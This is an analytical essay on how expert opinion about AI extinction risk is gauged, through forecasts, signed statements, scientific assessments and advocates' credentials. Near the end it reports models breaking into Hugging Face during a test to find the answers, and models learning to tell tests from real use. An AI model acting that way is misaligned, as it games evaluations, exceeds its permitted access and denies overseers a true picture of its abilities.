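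The two sides' estimates were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including extinction, a halving of the population and a collapse in how people rated their own well-being. The sceptics' median for severe harm from AI was 30 percent, and the concerned participants' was 40 percent. Because FRI extended the time limit and widened the definition together, the comparison cannot show which change mattered more. The result still weakens the claim that the 0.12 percent proves superforecasters consider AI safe. Some of the sceptics objected to being called unconcerned, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

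### The 2026 panel and the chance of mass death

FRI's newest figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and policy researchers. From 19 May to 10 June 2026, FRI asked them about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in the tournament. The panel answered separately for two 2030 scenarios, a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers and a rapid one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

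The medians for experts, from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, were as follows.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |

The 2 to 10 percent in the last row is the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, not the chance of extinction. Such a disaster would kill about 800 million people and could leave more than seven billion alive. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13 percent chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100, more than five times the figure for extinction. There is no reason to expect the same ratio from the panel, which consists of different people asked four years later. If the ratio did hold, 10 percent for the disaster would correspond to a little under 2 percent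 for extinction.

The panel's question also leaves out permanent disempowerment without mass death, which the AI Impacts surveys include, so the two sets of figures are estimates of different outcomes.

A reader also can't combine the 2 and 10 percent into one overall figure without knowing how likely each scenario is. The panel's often quoted 23 percent for rapid progress is a predicted share of votes, so it can't be used as that scenario's probability.

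The fivefold difference between the scenarios is more informative. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both argued that rapid progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with about 30 percent in the slow one. These shares depend partly on what forecasters counted as AI-related. Some argued that AI will soon be involved in every catastrophe, so a war or an engineered disease would usually count, while others treated those as separate dangers.

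The panel's forecasts for smaller disasters reversed the usual order. FRI asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent, the median expert 62 and the median member of the public 35. Superforecasters' low extinction forecasts therefore don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless. The panel most often expected these smaller disasters to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

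### How the forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compared the outcomes with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Neither group beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that such rules suited many of the questions, which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

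The groups tied overall but differed greatly on AI. FRI looked at the probabilities people had given to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
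| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On green technology, the experts were further off. The median expert had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were also further off about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. In both fields they had expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. The four AI results are also not independent tests, since a person who underestimated language models in general would have missed all of them in the same direction.

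FRI then checked whether the more accurate participants had given higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither side of the debate over regulation can therefore say that the tournament's best forecasters were the most worried or the least worried.

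More recent forecasts have also been too cautious about what AI can do. In April and May 2026, FRI asked the panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a new test result put an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

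Progress in mathematics was a larger surprise. The panel had given a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, on the equations that describe the flow of fluids. The panel's forecast was not a mistake, and it earns a respectable score of 0.16, but it left a 40 percent chance that this would not happen even by 2040, fourteen years later. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected a result of this kind in about 2054.

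Todd, a writer, argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in finding that doubters were wrong. He also scores his own forecasts, sometimes unfavorably. He joined the panel in August 2025 and gave a 7 percent chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

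According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things they predicted would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. The people with the most money at stake were therefore among the more accurate, which is evidence against dismissing their forecasts of AI's abilities as marketing, though it doesn't show whether they are right about the dangers.

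Forecasters were better at predicting AI's effects on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration could fairly cite this as support for their assumption that the world changes slowly.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found a similar split in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The technical predictions mostly held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. Estimating extinction risk requires both kinds of prediction, because the risk depends on how capable AI becomes and on what governments, companies and armies do about it.

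### Why good scores settle little about extinction

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but this explains only part of the gap between their extinction estimate and the AI experts'. After the tournament, the organisers asked them how likely AI-caused extinction by 2100 would be if human-level AI arrived by 2070. Their median answer was 1 percent, up from their original 0.38 percent but still only a third of the AI experts' 3 percent, which did not depend on that assumption. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, FRI went back to a few of the forecasters, and most did not want to change their answers.

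Waiting until 2100 would not settle the rest. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3 percent will have an error of 0.03 and a score of 0.0009, while a forecast of 0.38 percent will have an error of 0.0038 and a score of about 0.00001. The scores differ by less than 0.001, on a scale where the worst possible score is 1. On the question about the Mathematical Olympiad, the scores for forecasts of 2.3 and 8.6 percent differed by 0.12, over 130 times as much.

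Survival is also weak evidence about which forecaster understood the risk better. The more worried one gave survival a 97 percent chance and the less worried one gave it 99.62 percent. If humanity survives, someone who had considered the two equally credible should give the less worried one a 50.7 percent chance of being the better judge. If AI causes extinction instead, the 3 percent forecast will have given that outcome eight times the probability that the other did, but nobody will score it. This is so even though FRI's definition of extinction allows for almost 5,000 survivors. Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten article, makes the same point about survival. His estimate of the risk was 33 percent before he read the tournament results, and he then lowered it to between 20 and 25 percent.

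Organisers can immediately score how well participants predict other people's forecasts, which is a possible substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes. In the tournament, the best predictors of other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk from every source. This is only weak evidence for the lower estimates, because superforecasters outperformed experts mainly in predicting other superforecasters, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts.

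Smaller AI disasters could provide a test much sooner. The median expert and the median superforecaster on the 2026 panel both thought that if an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage occurs by 2050, there is an even chance that it will come by 2035. Such an event would improve the superforecasters' score more than the experts', because superforecasters gave it the higher probability, though many people would treat it as proof that the more worried experts had been right.

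## Signed statements and official scientific assessments

Survey respondents give anonymous numerical estimates of the risk. People who sign a public statement endorse a short text under their own names, but their signatures don't show how likely they think the danger is or which sentences they would have cut.

Lists of signatures also don't show how many people were asked to sign. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement when it appeared, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). That would be nearly everyone if the organisers had approached 400 people, but about 3.5 percent if they had approached 10,000. There is no public count of those who declined to sign, or of those who read the statement and disagreed. Polls that use the same wording can fill this gap. American voters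 and Harvard undergraduates have already been polled this way, and a random sample of AI researchers would be the obvious group to ask next.

| Statement | Organiser | Request | Main kinds of signer | Extinction in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Stop training the most powerful systems for six months | Academics, technology founders, the public | No |
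| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Treat the risk as a global priority | Academics, heads and staff of AI companies | Yes |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Ban superintelligence until two conditions are met | Scientists, politicians, celebrities, the public | Only in an introductory note |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it | US support for tools that could slow AI down | Heads and staff of AI companies | No |

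### What signers of the pause letter meant

On 28 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter dated six days earlier. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. It also raised concerns about propaganda, the automation of jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", and requested many policies, including watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm.

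Prominent signers of the open letter calling for a pause on AI development included the AI professors Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The Future of Life Institute now checks email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names. These checks may explain why its website lists 31,810 signatures, while reports in 2023 gave more than 50,000.

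Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, they emailed 143 signers, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer had not read the whole letter. One signer, by contrast, argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

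They all agreed that companies were developing AI too fast. Some wanted to give those companies an excuse to be careful, and others hoped to get the attention of regulators or the public. This was a course paper with a small sample that included nearly every early signer from MIT, so its proportions may not hold for the other signers. But a few cases like Vardi's are enough to show that signing doesn't imply agreeing with the whole text.

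The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is another example. Joe.My.God., a blog that reposted a news report on the letter, listed him among the signers. In September 2026, Marcus complained that the constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse. He has not necessarily changed his mind, because the letter never mentioned extinction. But an advocate who counts its signers as people who fear extinction would be including Marcus. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, warns in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its answers do not necessarily reflect the signers' views.

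### What a shorter text gains and loses

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety avoided most of these ambiguities by publishing a single 22-word sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center says it kept the statement short because people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

The short text attracted people who had much to lose from a pause. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all signed it. The pause letter had targeted companies like theirs. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Hinton, Bengio, professors from Chinese universities, and the researchers who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Leaders from Meta had not signed. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal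 contact.

The organisers got this breadth by leaving out nearly everything a government would need to act. The sentence sets no date, and "global priority" could mean a research budget or a treaty. The press release goes too far when it describes the signers as "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems, because their signatures show only that they consider it one. The list also includes philosophers, climate scientists and a former president of Estonia, whose support shows how widely the concern had spread but adds little technical evidence.

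Compared with the pause letter, the sentence is still better evidence that some leading AI scientists take extinction seriously. It contains only one claim, so signers could hardly have been endorsing something else. The motives of the company heads who signed are a separate problem, but Hinton, Bengio and the textbook authors signed it too.

The Future of Life Institute's short *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms humans at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". An introductory note lists possible extinction alongside concerns such as economic obsolescence and loss of liberty, so people may have signed for any of these reasons.

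The first signers included Bengio, Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, according to the Future of Life Institute's announcement, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Prince Harry also signed. The statement's own website has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute has listed 134,015 on another page. Neither total is a count of experts, but the list does show that people who agree on almost nothing else in politics will support a ban on superintelligence.

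The policy writer Dean Ball called the statement counterproductive. As thezvi reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball argued that any concrete version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign". Someone would have to decide which systems count, who inspects them and what happens to a country that refuses. This is a fair criticism of the statement as a policy, but it matters less if the aim is to find out who objects to building superintelligence, since people can oppose a goal before they know how to stop it.

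### The 2026 statement from inside the companies

Ball himself, who by then worked for OpenAI, signed the main statement of 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It warned that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but did not mention extinction. The website listed 1,171 signatures in July, and a congressman's endorsement, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), put the number above 1,300 by 4 August.

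Most of the signers know the technology first-hand. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. So did Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who a few weeks later became the best-known participants in the extinction debate. But not all the employees who signed were researchers. A copy of the list made on 28 July, akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, includes a recruiter and an account executive. It shows that 533 of the 1,134 signers worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Google had fewer signers than Anthropic despite being far larger, so its staff were much less likely to sign. They may have been less worried, or a smaller share of them may have heard about the statement or worked on AI.

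Almost a quarter of the signers, 267 people, withheld their names from the public. This suggests that signing carried some risk even at companies whose leaders had signed, and that other employees who agreed may have stayed off the list. Pressure could also encourage signing, since an employee may find it easy to sign something the chief executive has already endorsed. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

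Comments from 70 signers show that people with differing views could sign the text. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an internationally agreed slowdown or an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not consider the current pace dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that deliberate pacing "could do more harm than good" but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded from comments like these that signing did not mean agreement. The signers did agree that the option to slow down should exist, though they disagreed about whether to use it.

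O'Callahan (2026), a signer and software engineer at Google, responded in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* to the charge that signers like him want to hype their products or shut out competitors. He wrote that he signed because he agreed with the text, and that the signers he knows are sincere. He is well placed to judge their sincerity, but they could still be wrong, and he could know only a small part of the list.

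In March 2026, labour unions, religious groups and campaign organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). In July, economists led by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University published "We Must Act Now", whose first 200 or so signers included 16 Nobel laureates, as Axios reported in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Nobel laureates in economics have relevant expertise on jobs and growth, but their signatures should not be added to a tally of experts who fear extinction.

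Individual statements can be more specific than joint ones. When Coxon's warning became news in September, Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). His statement gives a cause and a rough date, which none of the four joint statements does for extinction, but it represents only his own view.

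### Counter-statements and dissenters

Some of the sharpest criticism of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter came from researchers whose work it cited. The letter referred to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Three days after the letter appeared, four of the paper's authors replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), accusing the organisers of "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the systems can do and draws attention away from the companies responsible for them. They wanted to address the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

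These critics favour regulation and want companies to disclose their training data, label synthetic media and answer for what their systems produce, so a company that quotes them against AI laws misrepresents their position. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, also said it was unclear what would count as "more powerful than GPT4", Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

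The critics overstated part of their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter asked about propaganda and called for watermarking and liability, and the critics themselves welcomed some of these proposals. Their claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is empirical, and the statement gives no evidence either way. The claim would be true if legislators had a fixed amount of attention and gave it to extinction instead of to workers or fraud, but false if alarm about extinction made them more willing to regulate AI in general. The statement also calls the danger imaginary without giving a reason to think that extinction is impossible.

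Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun said in October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Amodei "deluded". Sceptics have also collected signatures. In July 2023, BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter that described AI as a force for good rather than a threat to humanity, and more than 1,300 people signed it. For this letter too, we don't know how many people were asked to sign and declined, and the signers may also have meant different things. For example, the many optimists in the AI Impacts survey who still saw a serious chance of catastrophe could have signed it sincerely.

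The lists of signatories on the worried side are longer and have more famous names. This is weak evidence about how opinion divides, because people who think a disaster may be coming have more reason to organise a petition than people who expect nothing unusual.

### How researchers measured the consensus on climate

Counting signatures can mislead people about expert opinion, as an example from climate science shows. More than 31,000 Americans with science degrees, about as many people as signed the pause letter, have signed the Oregon Petition, which denies that there is convincing evidence of a coming catastrophe from greenhouse gases. Hardly any of them were climate scientists, and researchers had to use other methods to find out what climate scientists thought.

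In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman invited 10,257 earth scientists to take a poll, and 3,146 (31 percent) replied. Of those, 82 percent said human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Among the climate specialists who published mostly on climate change, 75 out of 77 said so. The well-known figure of 97 percent was therefore based on 77 people in this study, but agreement did rise with expertise.

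In 2010, William Anderegg and colleagues identified 1,372 climate researchers from signed statements and the author list of an official climate assessment. They then compared the publication records of those who accepted that humans were causing most of the warming with the records of those who did not. Of the most active publishers, 97 to 98 percent accepted it, and the sceptics had published much less on climate. Checking publication records makes signatures better evidence because it indicates what the signers know, though a dominant group could also make it hard for dissenters to publish.

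Other researchers counted papers instead of people. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts on global climate change. Three quarters explicitly or implicitly accepted the consensus on human-caused warming, a quarter took no position and none rejected it. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues classified 11,944 abstracts with the help of volunteers from a website that rebuts climate scepticism. Two thirds took no position on the cause of warming. Of the rest, 97 percent attributed warming to humans. Because the volunteers had a stake in the result, the team also asked authors to classify their own papers and got almost the same percentage.

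The fourth method is formal assessment, as used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments nominate scientists, and the panel's elected bureau chooses the authors. They review the evidence and use terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66 percent. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line.

### Which of these methods work for AI

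Researchers have polled AI scientists many times, but none of the polls has a subgroup comparable to Doran and Zimmerman's 77 climate specialists. The closest match would be AI safety researchers, who are self-selected. Climate specialists may also have chosen their field out of concern, but they could test their views against a century of temperature records.

No well-known study applies Anderegg's method to AI extinction risk. The Center for AI Safety makes an informal attempt when it points out that Hinton and Bengio are the two most cited computer scientists. A proper study would need an equally careful list of prominent people who reject the risk, starting with LeCun. It would also have to assume that citations for technical work indicate skill at judging extinction risk.

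Coding the literature would work worst. Suppose a team collected 10,000 AI papers, of which 100 discussed human extinction and 90 of those took the danger seriously. Cook's method would yield a 90 percent consensus based on 1 percent of the papers. Those 100 papers would come mostly from people who found the subject worth writing about. The other 9,900 would not show what their writers think about the risk, because a paper on image recognition has no reason to discuss extinction.

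Counting papers is also less informative about AI extinction risk than about climate change. Climate scientists can measure warming and test whether the sun or greenhouse gases better explain its pattern, so a count of their papers is partly a count of findings. Nobody can measure how often AI causes extinction. Researchers can run experiments on possible warning signs, such as whether a model resists being shut down, but whoever classifies the papers would have to decide whether a positive result "endorses" a risk of extinction. The remaining papers mostly present arguments, and repeating an argument in more papers doesn't add evidence.

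That leaves formal assessment, which suits this kind of question better because its authors can weigh arguments and experiments instead of counting them.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The British government chose Bengio as chair. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. More than 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of a panel that advises on the drafts, but the chair and the writers have the final say over the content.

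Governments cannot weaken the summary of the International AI Safety Report, as their delegates can with IPCC summaries. This gives more weight to the judgement of the chair, Yoshua Bengio. He is one of the most prominent people warning about AI, so a sceptic can reasonably object to his selection. The report's text is fairly restrained, however.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The report judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before releasing a model. It describes experts as divided on how probable loss of control is and gives no probability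 of its own.

The report records that some experts find such scenarios implausible and others think them serious enough to prepare for, but not how many hold each view. It has no equivalent of the IPCC's fixed scale for likelihood. Leaving out a number is defensible, given how much survey answers vary with the wording of the question. Without one, the report supports neither an advocate's claim that "the science shows a 10 percent risk" nor an opponent's claim that "the science shows no risk."

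The judgement about existing systems is also from February. By the end of July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into the company Hugging Face during an internal test. The models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and searched for the answers to the test, The Decoder reported. Under the report's definition, loss of control requires that people have no clear way to regain it, so this incident did not qualify. But it involved the kind of autonomous behaviour that the report had described as improving, and that behaviour is changing too quickly for a yearly report to stay current.

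### The United Nations panel

The United Nations General Assembly created a second body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General proposes members and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can come from any one country or institution. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

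The panel must produce a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it excluded military uses. The members can therefore assess whether loss of control is plausible, but they can't recommend a ban on superintelligence. They don't have to estimate probabilities. The Assembly's limits on nationality and affiliation stop one country or company from dominating the panel, a concern that organisers of open letters don't have. The limits don't ensure that many members have studied loss of control.

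The new panel also overlaps with the earlier efforts. Bengio, one of its members, chairs the International AI Safety Report and signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement. These five are therefore not fully independent confirmations of the danger, since each includes his opinion.

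## The credentials, funding and employment of safety advocates

Few people who argue for rules on AI have a scientific record like Bengio's. An official is more likely to hear from a researcher at an AI company, a think-tank analyst, a campaigner from a small nonprofit, or a fellow on loan to a legislator's office. Their technical experience ranges from building AI systems to never having trained one, and their pay comes from different sources, so the charge that safety advocates are not independent experts can be true of some groups but not others.

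### Doing the work and talking about it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do a field's work and add to it. People with interactional expertise cannot do the work, but they have talked with people who do it long enough to follow the reasoning and notice a weak answer. To test the idea, Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, answered a set of questions about their field, as did a physicist. Nine researchers compared the two sets of answers without knowing who wrote which. Seven could not tell, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

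An advocate who has never trained a model may still understand AI well enough to report accurately what researchers think, but settling a technical dispute between two researchers usually takes more expertise. Collins and Evans hold that this kind of understanding, which they call interactional expertise, comes from long contact with practitioners. An advocate who has only read the papers may therefore use the right terms but understand less than they seem to.

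In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne used the term "epistemic trespassing" for when experts pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne accepts that trespassing is hard to avoid when a question belongs to several fields, and thinks people in that position should usually be less confident than they feel.

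The risk of extinction from AI depends on politics as well as technology. Nobody has the expertise to contribute to every field involved, so anyone who gives a single probability for the whole risk is partly judging matters outside their expertise.

### What each group of advocates knows

The Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio clearly have contributory expertise in AI, as does Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. They can explain with authority how AI systems learn and why developers cannot fully predict what the systems will do. They have no comparable record on how society responds to new technology. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five or ten years. AI did become good at reading scans, but hospitals still train and hire radiologists, who do much more than read scans.

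Many technical safety researchers also have contributory expertise in machine learning, including the three OpenAI fired in October 2026. The three describe their careers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Tomek Korbak did a doctorate on training language models to do what people want and worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo Research, where he studied AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and was among the first to notice that models could recognise when they were being tested. Jasmine Wang has done more policy work. She interned on OpenAI's policy team in 2019, led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI to work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

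These researchers know most about current models. Someone who can measure whether a model hides its reasoning has useful evidence about one step toward a catastrophe, but that skill doesn't help them predict whether countries would keep to a treaty or whether a government would notice the danger in time.

Policy researchers work at think tanks and universities on subjects such as chip exports, legal liability and who should inspect powerful models. They usually have contributory expertise in policy analysis and interactional expertise in AI. A good policy researcher can explain how a licensing scheme would work and why earlier schemes failed, but must rely on others to judge how dangerous the licensed systems are. Policy research can also end before anyone drafts a law. The executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group in Washington, listed eleven proposals that researchers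 had published, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail.

Campaign staff know how legislatures work and how to get legislators' attention. The Center for AI Policy held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and its director estimated that the average staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. In that time, a campaigner mostly passes on other people's findings. A useful test of campaigners is therefore whether they report those findings accurately, for example by describing the 5 percent from the AI Impacts survey as a median estimate that includes disempowerment. A former employee of the Center acknowledged that its team had gaps in technical expertise.

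Fellows in government offices are the hardest group to describe, because some are scientists learning how a legislature works and others are policy analysts who have learned about AI. They brief officials, draft questions for hearings and comment on bills. Their access to officials matters more than their credentials, because a legislator's office may have nobody else who follows AI closely.

Nobody appears to have published a count of safety advocates' degrees or research papers, or a comparison with the people who lobby against AI rules. Such a count would need an agreed list of advocates, and none exists. Greenwood's comparison with drone bloggers may fit some advocates and clearly doesn't fit Korbak, but without a count nobody can say which kind of advocate is more typical.

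### The same tests for people who oppose rules

Yann LeCun has as much contributory expertise in deep learning as Hinton. When he argues that present-day language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, he is speaking about his own subject, though other leading researchers disagree. His "zero concerns" about extinction also depend on how people will design and use systems that nobody has built yet, so he is trespassing as much as Hinton is. Ballantyne's advice to be less confident conflicts most with extreme estimates, including LeCun's near-zero figure and Roman Yampolskiy's 99 percent.

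Economists rely on professional knowledge when they warn that a licensing law would protect large companies from competition. If they add that AI will be safe because earlier technologies turned out well, they are making a reasonable historical argument, but their training doesn't make it more reliable. Similarly, lawyers can show that a bill is vague or conflicts with federal law, but their opinion that no AI system could do what the bill is meant to prevent deserves no more weight than a campaigner's opinion that one could.

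Investors know what companies can raise money for and how rules might affect that. Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, also co-wrote one of the first popular web browsers in the 1990s. In a 2023 essay he dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity as a "category error", arguing that software is not alive and has no wants. That is a claim about machine learning and the philosophy of mind, and he is not known for contributing to either. He may be right, but his argument should be judged on its merits, not his credentials. It also doesn't address Russell's concern about badly chosen goals, which a system could follow without wanting anything in the human sense.

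### One large donor

Many nonprofit researchers and campaigners depend on a small group of philanthropists. The most important is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which recommends grants mainly to Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Berger and Oehlsen, who run the organisation, write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it started funding this work in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested. It paid for academic research, new institutions and training for people who might work in the field.

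In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admits that the field depends too much on one source of funding. It says that it and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and asks other donors to correct the two funders' blind spots. For example, it was slow to see that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that a smaller, independent fund had been paying for some.

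Its other reasons concern influence. A group's donors affect how officials see it, so a conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative donors, and a group that works on European policy benefits from European ones. Good Ventures also declines some opportunities that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding, and certain conservative groups may not suit it. Many leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, so they have to raise at least another dollar elsewhere for every dollar they take from Good Ventures.

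People appealing to rich donors naturally stress that more donors are needed, and some of their reasons are about appearances. Having ten donors who all want the same thing makes a campaign less vulnerable to losing any one of them, but no more likely to be right. Still, the admission about blind spots is unflattering enough to be credible.

Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropic spending on climate change was $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. David Sacks's figure of over $1 billion from a handful of donors is therefore plausible if it covers several years. However, much of the money pays for laboratory research and training rather than campaigns.

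The donors also have close ties to AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy pledged $30 million to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's head, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in it early, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. Moskovitz has since moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle, which removes most of his personal financial stake.

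Even the prize-winning scientists have some connection to this money. Open Philanthropy gave over $5 million to start Russell's research centre at Berkeley in 2016, and it was among the first backers of LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in 2025. Neither man needs these grants to make a living, though their staff may well. Bengio was warning about AI two years before he founded LawZero.

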